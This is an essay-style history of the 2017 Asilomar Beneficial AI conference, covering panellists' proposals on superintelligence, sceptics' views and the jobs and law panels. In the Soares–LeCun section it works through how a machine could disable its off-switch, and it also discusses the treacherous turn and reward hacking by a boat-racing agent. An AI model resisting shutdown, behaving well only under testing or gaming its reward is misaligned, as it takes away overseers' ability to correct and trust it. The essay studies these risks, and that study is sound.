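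But neither of them was on the superintelligence panel that afternoon. Metz describes a later debate that gives an idea of what a direct confrontation might have sounded like. It took place in March 2018 at an exclusive conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs, and The New York Times obtained a recording. Harris warned that a race towards AI might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." Etzioni then went up on stage and spent three minutes attacking Harris's position. He said that among AI scientists, the idea that they should start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". Harris and Etzioni had both been at Asilomar, but FLI put them on separate panels. The 2018 debate shows that people outside the superintelligence panel could disagree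 with it sharply, but it came after another year of public argument and at a different event, so it can't show what Etzioni would have said to Harris in 2017.

### What survives

The superintelligence panel was among the first videos to appear. The page for it on Sam Harris's website, *Superintelligence* (2017), is dated 30 January. In its newsletter of 2 February, the Future of Life Institute shared a sample of five videos: the panel and talks by Bostrom, Bengio, Brynjolfsson and Scherer. It promised many more on its YouTube channel. The discussion with LeCun and Etzioni was not in the sample, but it was online by 19 February, when a blogger recommended it in *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) along with talks by Russell and LeCun. On 21 February the institute added a separate page for the recordings, *BAI Videos*.

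That page and the original schedule are both still online. The schedule links to videos and slides but not to transcripts, so anyone who wants a speaker's exact words has to go to the recording. The nearest substitute for a transcript of the superintelligence panel is a pair of articles on the website Big Think, which quote the speakers with time marks, including a remark by Musk at 35:05. The time marks make the quotations easy to check, which is necessary because both articles contain errors. They wrongly place Hassabis at "MIT's DeepMind" and give "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" as the name of the whole conference, when it was the title of one afternoon.

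## What the superintelligence panel said should be done

The superintelligence panel spent part of its hour on what people should do. *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017) lists the panel's topics as a round of quick questions, the timescale, how to slow things down, risks and mitigations, and upsides. Bostrom, Hassabis, Musk and Kurzweil all made proposals, some of which conflict. Bostrom wanted the leading developer to be far enough ahead of its rivals that it could be careful, while Musk feared what a small group so far ahead might do to everyone else.

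The fullest written record of these remarks is the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, which quotes them at length but without timestamps. Someone evidently transcribed the quotations by ear, because Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT appears as "Eric Rinolson". The article's summary is less reliable than its quotations. It says the panellists "mostly agreed" on an urgent need for international governance, but the article names only four of the nine as speakers. Of those, only Hassabis talks about coordination between governments, and he expected it to be hard.

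### A lead long enough to slow down

According to the Trustless Computing Association, Bostrom called the overall pace of AI research "a fairly hard variable to change very much" because big forces were pushing on it. He looked instead for the "highest elasticity option", meaning whatever would change most for a given effort, and suggested that this was how far ahead the leader was. He thought whoever reached superintelligence first should have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition.

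Bostrom had set out the reasoning earlier that afternoon in his talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017). He began with Lee Sedol's remarks about AlphaGo. Lee had expected to win by "a near landslide", but within days of the first game he said he felt powerless. Bostrom's one-word answer to the session's question, what was likely to follow human-level AI, was superintelligence. He said that to improve the odds of a good outcome, people had to solve the problems of intelligence itself, control that still works as systems grow more capable, and governance.

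Bostrom's argument about governance starts from openness, or how much of their science, source code and training data developers share. Openness shrinks the gap between the leading developer and the nearest follower. He suggested that the gap might be a couple of years if developers share little and a few months if they share a lot. If they share everything, it is zero. He acknowledged that a small gap makes it less likely that a small group will keep all the benefits for itself.

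He then described three situations in which a small gap could be disastrous. In the first, a finished system needs significant extra work to make it safe, so a developer who skips that work overtakes one who stops to do it. In the second, a system performs worse at first when it is run safely, so careful developers fall behind careless ones. The third is what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology attack becomes so much easier than defence that any small, reasonably competent group could destroy the world, whatever everyone else did. If that is true of the technology that superintelligence makes possible, it is not enough for most developers to be careful.

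Bostrom's slides recommend "openness for now", with preparations for a more closed period later. The leading groups would coordinate or pool their research, hold back science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and credibly commit to sharing the benefits and the influence. His remark on the panel summarised work already under way, since the Future of Humanity Institute mentions recent reports by him and his co-authors on openness and on technological races. Openness now uses up the lead that the plan depends on later, and the slides don't describe how anyone would recognise when to switch.

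The case for a lead also depends on whether some safety work has to wait until the system exists. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who attended the conference, treats this as an open question in *Governing the AI Revolution*, where he asks whether developers can do safety work in parallel with the rest or only at the start or the end. If they can do all of it in parallel, the leader doesn't need to pause. An experiment at OpenAI suggests why some safety work might have to come late. As Metz describes it, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the program did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. The researchers probably could not have caught that behaviour before they had a program to watch.

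### Agreed procedures

Hassabis said that "the most capable" developers should agree on safety protocols or procedures, or perhaps agree that they should verify their systems and that this would take three years. When someone asked him for the core challenge to work on now, he named coordination. According to the Trustless Computing Association, he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety because it adds nothing to a system's capability and may even hold it back. Dafoe also quotes this remark, in slightly different words, and dates it to January 2017.

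The agreement would give the leader time to be careful even if its lead was short, because its rivals would be waiting too. The fifth Asilomar Principle is that developers should cooperate in much the same way. But a developer who waits has to believe that the others are also waiting, and outsiders can't easily see what a laboratory is training. Hassabis himself said that coordination would be hard once national governments were involved. He also believed people had given too little thought to how many such AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

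He has kept to this approach. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would test new models up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor added that the laboratories might coordinate a slowdown if the tests found major risks.

### Access, a brain link and a regulator

Musk asked what a good world with superintelligence would look like. He named two requirements. The first was a faster connection between brains and machines. He said people with phones were already cyborgs, but the connection was slow, particularly for output. It takes a second to recognise a face in a photograph and much longer to type a description of it. He asked for "a high bandwidth interface to the cortex" (35:05 in the recording, as quoted by Big Think) so that a digital layer could work with the brain as closely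 as the brain's own parts work with each other. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company that aims to build such an interface.

A faster connection would help only if the AI became part of the person using it, because speed alone would not improve a machine's goals. Musk assumed the two would merge, and said the AI would then be "tied to our consciousness, tied to our will". If a superintelligence were instead a separate agent with its own goals, a direct connection to people's brains could make matters worse. The connection would also have to be ready before the superintelligence was. Musk told the panel that an AI as smart as the most inventive human might be only days away from being smarter than all of humanity, which would leave no time to develop brain surgery.

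His second requirement was that access be open to everyone. If only a small group had these powers, he said, its members would become dictators over everyone else. At 51:47 he cited Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, for the view that freedom lies in the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration. He thought the future would be good as long as people had their faster link and "anyone can get it if they want it". Big Think also gives the time mark for this remark. At 36:38 he said such a world would probably be more equal than the present one.

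One panelist, probably Musk, also called for a regulator. He argued that governments regulate aircraft, cars, drugs and food because they can endanger the public, and that AI belongs in the same category. The Trustless Computing Association prints the passage without a name, but Big Think attributes its joke about regulators being "a bit of a buzzkill" to Musk. The speaker also mentions dealing with regulators all the time, which fits Musk, who ran a car company and a rocket company. That July, Musk argued for acting quickly because by the time governments react to a disaster with AI, "it's too late", in remarks quoted by Fortune (2017).

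Broad access to powerful AI is harder to combine with regulation than Musk made it sound. Airliners are easier to inspect because only a few companies build them, whereas if anyone can get a powerful AI, regulators have to watch everyone. Musk could answer that a regulator would license the people who build the systems and leave the users alone, but he doesn't say so in the published quotations.

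### Kurzweil and the other five

Kurzweil thought that technologists should do all they could to make AI safe, but that this would not be enough. He asked the audience to imagine that technologists had done the job perfectly, but that the political system had meanwhile become "totalitarian and evil", either in part of the world or under a single world government. A perfectly obedient AI would then obey the wrong people. *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence*, published by 33rd Square the following month, also reports him as saying that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. He offered no plan for either, but thought that part of the struggle lay in politics and social policy.

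Harris argued for starting safety work early. At 16:25, as quoted by Big Think, he said that people find it consoling to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off, and that this assumes "you know how long it will take to build this safely". If making it safe takes 60 years and superintelligence is 50 years away, the work should have started ten years ago. Harris also pointed out that greater intelligence might cure diseases such as cancer, so a delay would have a downside too.

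Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* quotes Selman as expecting machines to pass human level in a number of areas, but not all at once. "It will be an uneven process," he said. This expectation complicates several of the remedies.

None of these written accounts quotes a remedy from Russell, Chalmers or Tallinn. Russell probably favoured research on value learning, since Conn lists him as speaking about it at the workshop. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of value learning in which a machine works out what people want from what they do, comes first in Bostrom's list of technical research. Selman spoke at the workshop in a session on verification and safe self-modification. Both men were therefore working on the technical half of the problem, but this doesn't establish what they told the panel. There is little evidence that the panel as a whole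 favoured any one remedy.

### Two developers six months apart

A made-up case shows where the remedies conflict. Developer A finishes a human-level system today, and developer B will finish one in six months. Either system could become a superintelligence, and neither is safe to run at full strength without more work.

Under Bostrom's plan, A keeps its methods secret and spends its six-month lead on safety. Whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes, and estimates vary widely. Dafoe quotes an unnamed speaker as saying that safety is "not a hard problem if we have two years" with the finished system and almost impossible if we don't. Hassabis mentioned three years for verification. The table compares these estimates with a more hopeful one of four months. It also adds two other leads from Bostrom's talk, in which he associated little sharing with a lead of a couple of years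 and complete openness with no lead.

| A's lead over B | Safety takes four months | Safety takes two years | Safety takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 20 months to spare | Just enough | 12 months short |
| Six months | 2 months to spare | 18 months short | 30 months short |
| None | 4 months short | 24 months short | 36 months short |

A six-month lead is therefore a remedy only if the remaining work is fairly quick. According to Dafoe's slides, safety could also add anything from 10% to 1,000% to the money, time or talent that development requires. If A took five years to build its system, 10% more time would be six months, which the lead just covers, and 1,000% more would be fifty years.

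The lead also shrinks if the safe version of a system improves more slowly than an unsafe one. If A's safe system improves at 80% of the speed of B's unsafe one, A loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month. B would close a six-month lead in 30 months and a one-month lead in five.

Now suppose A follows Musk and shares everything. B has the system today as well, so neither can dominate the other. But neither can pause, because whichever stops for four months falls four months behind. Wide access works well if the systems are already safe to hand out, or if careful owners can defend themselves against careless ones. It goes badly in any of Bostrom's three situations.

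Bostrom's plan has the opposite weakness. Suppose A does its four months of safety work without a mistake and then switches the system on. If takeoff lasts days, A will already control the world when B's system arrives two months later. Bostrom wanted the leader to commit credibly to sharing benefits and influence, but by then nobody would be strong enough to hold A to its promise. Other people would need to get a share in A, or a say in how it is run, while they could still insist on one. The plan also places no conditions on who A is, which was Kurzweil's worry. If A is a dictatorship's laboratory, it will use the six months to build an AI that reliably serves the dictator.

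"Anyone can get it" could mean that anyone can use the system or that anyone can have the methods behind it. If it meant only use, Musk and Bostrom might partly agree. A could keep the methods secret until they were safe and then let everyone use the system. But A would still have the system to itself for several months, which is the concentration of power that Musk wanted to prevent.

Under Hassabis's remedy, A and B agree to wait for each other, so the time they have for safety work depends on their lead over developer C. If C is two years behind A, they have two years instead of six months. Bostrom's idea of pooling research among trusted leading groups would have the same effect. B has good reason to accept because it is behind. A has to give up its lead and trust B not to carry on in secret, so the agreement depends mostly on whether the leading developer is willing. In January 2017,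 after AlphaGo, DeepMind was arguably the leader.

All these calculations assume that A gets a human-level system on a particular day, and they count time from then. If Selman was right, there may be no such day. A could be a year ahead of B in programming and a year behind in biology, and neither would know which of them was supposed to slow down.

### Brynjolfsson's question about winners

After Musk described his good future, Brynjolfsson asked from the audience how likely it was. He recalled that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had told an earlier panel that people care about their relative as well as their absolute income. Brynjolfsson asked whether AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, with whoever is ahead pulling further ahead, or whether many people could have access to it. He also asked what mechanisms would produce the widely shared prosperity Musk had suggested.

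Dafoe mentions three ordinary economic reasons to expect a few winners, even without superintelligence: research has high upfront costs, serving one more customer costs almost nothing, and established companies have an advantage. A company with many customers can spread its research costs among them, charge less than a newcomer can, and use the revenue to fund the next round of research. Giving everyone access to the product does not prevent this. If everyone owned an excellent AI assistant but paid the same company for it, most people would be richer in absolute terms but poorer relative to the company's owners.

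The Trustless Computing Association's account places the passage about regulators directly after this question but does not identify it as the reply. If it was the reply, it did not address the question, because an agency that stops a product from endangering the public does not control who profits from it. Aircraft regulators have made flying very safe, but only a handful of companies make large airliners. Bostrom's earlier slides came closer to an answer than anything else on stage. They presented openness as a way to reduce the risk of monopoly now, and a commitment to share the benefits as a way to reduce it later. He did not suggest how to enforce that commitment.

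### How firmly they spoke

The panellists hedged these proposals, most often with a conditional or a "perhaps". Bostrom said that it would be great if the transition went slowly, and that "perhaps" the lead was the best thing to work on. At one point, if the Trustless Computing Association heard him correctly, he said that progress might go slowly only if a single developer could stop and think, and that "maybe" this was a reason for a society in which AI is restricted and unified. He neither endorsed this drastic idea nor ruled it out. His qualifiers probably reflect real uncertainty, since his slides are just as tentative about how large the gap would be.

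The panelists also hedged by not specifying who has to act. They said the "most capable" should agree, whoever gets there first should have a lead, and "some" government agency should regulate. This too is defensible, because nobody in 2017 knew which laboratory would be in front, and a proposal that named one would have quickly gone out of date. But Hassabis led DeepMind, which any list of the most capable laboratories would have included. He did say that "we should verify these systems", but "we" could mean the whole field, and he doesn't name DeepMind in either written version of his remarks.

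Musk apologised for suggesting regulation and joked that regulators were killjoys, then said flatly that AI was a public risk and that he thought regulation would come. The joke made an unwelcome proposal easier for a room of technologists to hear, but he didn't withdraw it. It was the firmest of the policy proposals, and a regulator would presumably have had authority over OpenAI, which he had helped to found, though the proposal called for a government to act rather than Musk himself.

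No speaker commits his own organisation to anything in the quoted remarks. The accounts quote only part of the hour, so someone may have done so in a part they left out. But if Hassabis had promised to delay a system for three years, or Musk had promised to have OpenAI submit to inspection, at least one writer would probably have reported it.

It would be unfair to criticize the speakers much for this, since six of the nine had no AI laboratory to commit. Kurzweil was one of many engineering directors at Google, and Hassabis would have needed the company's agreement before promising a delay that might cost it a great deal of money. Rivals who publicly agree on when to release their products may also violate competition law. By Bostrom's argument, a careful leader who announced a pause alone could lose the lead to someone less careful. The question in Conn's schedule, "What would we like to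 happen?", was also about the speakers' preferences rather than their commitments.

But Hassabis could have gone further than a wish without making a binding promise. He could have named a test result that would make him argue for a pause inside Google, or said what DeepMind would want to see from a rival before agreeing to wait. Either statement would have carried little risk for him in January 2017, when human-level AI seemed a long way off, and would have given the other laboratories something specific to respond to.

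## Disagreement in the other filmed panels

LeCun and Etzioni, two of the sceptics FLI filmed, spoke on Saturday morning, some hours before the superintelligence panel. They joined six others on a panel about whether and when people would build human-level AI. LeCun also argued with Nate Soares of MIRI during that afternoon's panel on technical research. On Friday and Sunday, economists, executives and lawyers discussed much more immediate harms. The sceptics' statements from a year earlier help show whether they had changed their minds by the conference.

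### LeCun and Ng in December 2015

In December 2015, LeCun and Andrew Ng spoke at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, held at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported that neither wanted to spend time on human-level AI because they thought it was too far off. LeCun said of the term, "I don't know what that means really." Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. Both mentioned the likelihood of another "AI winter", a period in which research stalls for years or decades.

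LeCun also made an argument about danger that didn't depend on dates. He said machines "won't have the drives that make humans do bad things to each other". He could think of no reason to build curiosity or an instinct for self-preservation into a machine.

Shane Legg of DeepMind, on the same panel, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and thought a change of this size justified preparing in advance. The psychologist Gary Marcus said people needed to prepare for better AI as well as for AGI, because security problems had already appeared. Ng conceded that he was glad other people were studying AI ethics, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it.

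Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed more about when to start work on safety than about whether to do it. If she was right, much of the agreement that FLI celebrated at Asilomar already existed thirteen months earlier. But she was writing for FLI, which had an interest in finding agreement, and Ng's remark shows how little that agreement could amount to, since a researcher can be glad that somebody else is doing the work without committing to any of it.

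Although LeCun was impatient with the term, he and colleagues at New York University ran a symposium on the future of the field in January 2016, which he must already have been organising when he spoke the previous December. Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, described the speakers as discussing how to make sure the future was good.

### Who gave a date for human-level AI

The eight people on the Saturday morning panel were Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Schmidhuber, Anca Dragan (a roboticist at Berkeley), Guru Banavar of IBM and Tom Gruber of Apple. Half of them worked for large technology companies. Banavar had led the team behind new technologies in IBM's Watson family. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, these were designed to "augment human expertise", which is a more modest aim than matching it.

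Conn's schedule gives the session's question as whether human-level AI would happen and, if so, when and how. The "when" is the hardest part to recover without a transcript. Alexander's notes on Slate Star Codex list ten impressions of the conference, but none includes a date for human-level AI. The slides from LeCun's and Bengio's own talks are stronger written evidence, but neither set contains a year.

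Bengio headed one slide "Where We Are: Still Far Away", and LeCun wrote that his own group's work on predicting video was "far from a complete solution". Both men answered the question of "when" by listing what researchers still had to solve. This is a hedge because it doesn't commit them to a decade, but colleagues can check a few years later whether someone has solved the problems, while a forecast of 2060 can't be checked until about 2060. Either man may have given a year when asked on stage, which his slides would not show.

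Hassabis's talk is online only as a video. According to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he had said in a public lecture, apparently in 2015, that human-level AI was "many decades away" and, in the same sentence, that the debate should start now. So the head of the laboratory trying hardest to build human-level AI had recently put it about as far off as the sceptics did, but unlike them he thought it was already worth debating. The other five panellists gave no talks at the main conference, so the panel video is the only evidence of any dates they may have offered.

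### The obstacles

In his talk *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) named common sense as the main obstacle. One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." A person knows at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". The reader has to know that things fit only inside larger things, because grammar doesn't help here. LeCun thought machines would have to learn such things the way babies do, by watching the world and predicting what they haven't yet seen.

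He supported this by comparing how much a machine can learn from each attempt at a task. In supervised learning, the method behind most commercial AI at the time, people label the examples, while in reinforcement learning the machine gets only an occasional reward. He compared learning as a whole to a cake.

| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per trial | Part of the cake |
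|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits | Icing |
| Predictive (unsupervised) | Any part of its input from the other parts | Millions of bits, though unreliable ones | Sponge |

LeCun used a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, to show why the sponge mattered. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a person lives for about a billion seconds. Receiving one label every second would give a person only one label for every 100,000 connections, far too few to set them all. Hinton estimated that the senses supply about 100,000 constraints a second, which adds up to about 100 trillion over a lifetime, or one for each connection.

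LeCun also disagreed here with DeepMind, whose AlphaGo owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning. He wrote that reinforcement learning without a model of the world works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". A car can't learn to steer by crashing a million times, the way a program can harmlessly lose a million games of Go. LeCun wanted the machine to predict the results of several actions before acting, then take the one with the best predicted result. On a slide headed "Not a jab at RL", he softened the criticism by pointing out that Facebook did reinforcement learning too and had won a 2016 competition at the video game Doom.

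LeCun admitted that prediction had its own difficulty. If a falling block could tip left or right, a machine trained to minimise its average error will predict a blur in the middle, which never happens. He proposed adversarial training, in which one network generates possible futures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first has to produce a specific, plausible outcome.

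Bengio agreed with most of this diagnosis. According to his Friday talk, *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017), all of the industry's successes relied on pure supervised learning, and the networks still learned superficial clues. A network might label a photograph as containing an animal because of green foliage in the background. A two-year-old, by contrast, understands a good deal of physics without labels. Bengio added five items to LeCun's list: discovering causes, learning over several timescales at once, understanding language, learning from a single example, and having enough computing power for models that could hold as much knowledge as a person.

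He wasn't gloomy about deep learning in general. Part of his talk explained why it worked, using the example of a network that recognises people by separate features, such as whether someone wears glasses, is female or is a child. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. A network that learns each feature separately can handle combinations that weren't in its training examples, while a method that treats every combination as a new case needs examples of them all.

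One of the missing pieces on Bengio's list directly concerned safety. He wanted predictive models good enough for a machine to reason about dangerous situations it had rarely or never observed. Sceptics and safety researchers shared this research problem, and a person could work on it without holding any opinion about superintelligence.

Parts of this programme succeeded sooner than the word "far" might suggest. Bengio had a slide on attention, a technique he had helped to develop, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Google's researchers built the transformer around it five months later. LeCun's slides list filling in missing words as a kind of predictive learning, and large language models later acquired most of their knowledge by predicting the next word. Nothing on the two men's slides suggests that they expected results so quickly.

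### Whether the sceptics had moved

The most striking change from 2015 comes near the end of LeCun's slides, under the heading "Aligning the Objective with Human Values", where he proposed giving a machine an objective in two parts. One is a hardwired safeguard that learning cannot alter, which he called "the instinct". The other is learned from the machine's human trainers. A network learns to tell the trainers' actions from the machine's, and the machine is trained to act so that the network can't tell the difference. If the training works, the network becomes a measure of what the trainers want. LeCun added in brackets, "for once, I'm agreeing with Stuart Russel".

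LeCun, who had recently declined to discuss human-level AI, presented a plan for keeping it aligned with human interests and credited the field's best-known advocate of safety research. The plan included an unalterable safeguard, which implies that such a machine could go wrong. Around the same time, LeCun's laboratory proposed a way of measuring progress towards AGI, and MIRI took this as a sign that AGI was becoming a fashionable goal.

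But the plan is compatible with almost everything LeCun said in 2015. He argued then that machines would have only the drives that people gave them, and in 2017 he said which drives to give. He still thought that the central technical problem was unsolved. He was also hedging when he joked that he agreed with Russell "for once", since he was agreeing about a method and implying that they usually disagreed about other things. The slides are good evidence that LeCun had become more willing to discuss the subject and to use Russell's vocabulary, but they give little reason to think he considered the danger greater or nearer than before.

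Bengio's position was similar, though there is no comparable statement of his from 2015. He accepted that someone could build an AI that understood the world but had little influence on it. In practice, he thought, people would want machines that act, and these would have to incorporate human values. Since people disagree about ethics, he expected that the machines would have to learn values rather than receive them as a list. He asked, "How will we train wise AI?" but did not offer an answer. He was evidently concerned about the values of machines, even though a LessWrong post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, counted him with LeCun and Ng among researchers publicly sceptical of imminent extinction from AI.

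LeCun, Bengio and Russell all favoured inverse reinforcement learning as a way of giving machines human values. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called it the cutting edge of the field but described two problems with it. The first is that people's values predict their actions rather badly, so a machine that observed a smoker who wanted to quit might infer that he treasured cigarettes. The second, more serious problem is that the method looks for a consistent goal behind people's behaviour, and they may not have one. A machine that assumed they did could settle on a goal that predicted their actions very well but that they would find monstrous.

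Ng had said in 2015 that unemployment was the biggest challenge, and at Asilomar FLI put him on the panel about work. His place on that panel is not evidence that his views on human-level AI had changed.

### Soares and LeCun

The panel on technical research had six members: Amodei, Soares, Legg, Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind and FLI, Richard Mallah of FLI and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. All of them worked on making AI safe or had an employer that did. FLI asked them what people could do now to improve the odds of a good outcome. The sharpest disagreement anyone flagged was between Soares and LeCun, who was not on the panel. According to MIRI's newsletter, they had a "back-and-forth" at 22:00 in the recording.

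The newsletter gives the timestamp of the exchange in the video but does not describe what was said. Both men's positions around 2017 are known from other sources, and they conflict on a specific point. The account below reconstructs those positions, and either man may have argued something narrower on stage.

LeCun assumed that a machine has the drives its designers give it, that designers can install a safeguard that learning won't erode, and that the machine can learn the rest of its objective from people. A dangerous machine would therefore be badly designed, and engineers are used to finding and fixing bad designs.

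Soares's institute started from the observation that a machine can resist being switched off simply because it can't achieve its goal while it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task and estimates a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8 if it leaves the switch alone. If the effort of disabling the switch takes 1 point off its score, its expected score is 9, so it disables the switch.

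LeCun's safeguard can be included in the same calculation as a penalty for disabling the switch. If the designers set the penalty at 5 points, disabling the switch would leave the machine with 4, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the task is worth 100 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 80 and disabling it is worth 94, even after the penalty. In general, disabling the switch scores higher whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task exceeds the effort plus the penalty. A fixed penalty that works for small tasks will therefore fail for large enough ones.

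LeCun could naturally reply that "immutable" should mean absolute, so that no reward can outweigh the safeguard, but the safeguard would still be hard to define. The machine might talk its operator out of using the switch, or finish the task before the operator arrives, without touching the switch. A rule broad enough to forbid all such moves might also stop the machine from explaining what it is doing. Soares and his colleagues had spent several years looking for a design that would accept correction without resisting or inviting it, and had found none that met all their requirements.

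At this point the dispute is about evidence rather than logic. LeCun could say that engineers will discover the gaps in a safeguard while the machines are still too weak to do harm, as they do with brakes and aircraft. Soares could reply that a weak machine leaves the switch alone because it can't reach it, so engineers can't infer from its good behaviour how a stronger one would act. Alexander's notes also discussed a worse possibility, often called the treacherous turn, in which a capable machine might behave well during tests because it expects to gain more freedom by doing so. Nobody at the time could read a network's intentions from its connections.

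Some of the best support for Soares came from Bengio's talk the day before. If a network can mistake greenery for an animal, the part of LeCun's objective that learns from people can make the same kind of error. It might learn to pursue something that usually accompanies human approval, such as a satisfied tone of voice, instead of the approval itself. But the example also supports LeCun, because researchers had found the greenery error in weak systems and were working on it. Neither side could show in 2017 whether the dangerous errors would also appear in weak systems.

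LeCun made much the same case two years later in an online debate with Russell and others. He wrote that the argument about machines protecting themselves would be relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build a superintelligence gave it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the same exchange, recorded as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he also insisted that he understood the argument perfectly well. By then, at least, he was denying that competent people would make the mistake, which is a claim about engineers and the organisations that employ them. The sum above doesn't cover that claim, and a theorem couldn't settle it.

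### Safety work for the systems of the day

Amodei took a third view. The written account of it closest in date to the conference is from July 2017. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (Kaufman, 2017) summarises a talk with him for a project on the risks of superintelligence. In that account, Amodei thought the most worthwhile safety research also solved problems in existing systems.

He reasoned that an intelligent system predicts, acts on its predictions and pursues goals, and that researchers had put most of their effort into the first two. They could do this because the goals were simple to state, such as winning at Go or reading handwriting. If machines became very good at predicting and acting while people still had little experience specifying complicated goals, the first attempt to give a powerful machine such a goal might go wrong. So he wanted work on goals to catch up.

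In an example he gave from his own group, people watched pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices and used those predictions to reward the first. It requested human judgements only where its predictions were most uncertain. Legg co-authored this work, so two members of the Asilomar panel were collaborating across rival laboratories within months of the panel. The method needs less from people than LeCun's version does, since they can often recognise a good performance that they could never give themselves.

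Kaufman asked Amodei why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons, given that companies want machines that do as they are told. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will do too little of it. He added that the field had many more promising ideas than people, so what it explored depended heavily on what researchers happened to find interesting.

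Amodei also thought such work kept researchers honest, because experiments would show them when they were wrong. MIRI's programme of "highly reliable agent design" was much more theoretical, and Kaufman remarked that Amodei's view matched his own earlier doubts about mathematical work of that sort. Experiments on today's systems give feedback only about the failures those systems have, which is the same weakness that Soares's position exposes in LeCun's. Amodei's preference is still easier to defend than relying on theory alone, since the work is useful even if superintelligence never arrives, and a sceptic such as Ng would have had no reason to object to it.

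His account also connects the technical panel with the morning's. Amodei told Kaufman that the risk was much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", and lower if it needed many new discoveries, because these would take time and work on goals could keep pace. LeCun and Bengio had spent their talks listing the discoveries they thought necessary. By Amodei's reasoning, their lists implied that the risk was lower as well as that AGI was further off. If AGI needed fewer discoveries than they listed, the sceptics would have been wrong about both.

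### Jobs, law and nearer harms

The economics panels took place on Friday afternoon. Ng discussed automation at work with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Daniela Rus and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman then discussed the wider economy with the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew McAfee. Hoffman said that people care about their relative income, a point Brynjolfsson took up with Musk the next day.

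Most of the economists at the meeting seemed convinced that technological unemployment was "real, important, and happening already", as Alexander put it on Slate Star Codex. A few of them cited a new paper by Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that each additional robot eliminated about seven jobs and that one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by 1.2% to 1.6%. Nobody could offer a comparable estimate for superintelligence, and the slides about human-level AI contained no claim as firm as the economists' view.

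One economist answered the familiar point that new machines have always created as many jobs as they destroyed by comparing workers to horses. The number of horses rose after the stirrup made them more useful, and again after railways took over their longest journeys, but it fell after the car arrived. Past inventions may have affected human workers the way the stirrup affected horses, while AI may affect them the way the car did.

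Even so, the agreement was weaker than it sounded. In 2015 LeCun had cited the steam engine as a reason for calm about jobs, and Ng and Brynjolfsson had told him that technology now moved too fast for the comparison. LeCun and Ng, the two leading sceptics about human-level AI, therefore disagreed on this question. Alexander wondered whether economists who go to AI conferences are typical of their profession, and checked a standing panel of prominent economists, who were uncertain but leaned the same way. When Acemoglu and his co-author published the paper in 2020, they put the fall in wages at 0.42%, about a third of the lower figure people were quoting after Asilomar. The paper was also about industrial robots rather than software that learns.

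The economists were also less firm about remedies. Alexander was surprised by how many people thought the answer was to teach unemployed truck drivers to code. He had wanted to ask how this would work when between 30% and 50% of children fail high school algebra, but the panel moved on while he was looking up the statistic. He acknowledged that one such scheme had turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers. Retraining puts most of the effort on the drivers. In his account, nobody proposed that companies automate more slowly or pay for the disruption they cause, though people from several of those companies were on stage.

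On Sunday morning FLI put Kate Crawford, an industry critic, on the panel about AI and law with two industry representatives, Sam Altman and Kent Walker of Google. The law professor Ryan Calo and the lawyer Matt Scherer were also on the panel. The ethics panel that followed included Francesca Rossi of IBM, the philosophers Huw Price and Margaret Boden, Wendell Wallach of Yale and Kay Firth-Butterfield. The videos are the record of who said what on both panels.

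Alexander recorded one legal worry that kept coming up during the conference, but not who raised it. Most learning systems can't give reasons for their decisions. He imagined a prisoner who asks why he was refused parole and learns that nobody knows and nobody can find out. Even a very accurate system would be hard to accept if nobody could explain its decisions. The same opacity makes the treacherous turn frightening, so in this case the near-term and distant harms require the same research. DeepMind already had a small version of the problem, and employed a Go master to explain AlphaGo's moves to its developers.

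On this evidence, the speakers were firmer when describing present harms than when discussing superintelligence, and with good reason, since an economist can count robots and jobs. They were no firmer about what anyone should give up. On human-level AI, LeCun and Bengio hedged in their slides by listing unsolved problems instead of giving a date. In Friday's discussion of jobs, people hedged less openly, by showing enthusiasm for a remedy that somebody else would have to carry out.

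## How the 23 principles were agreed and worded

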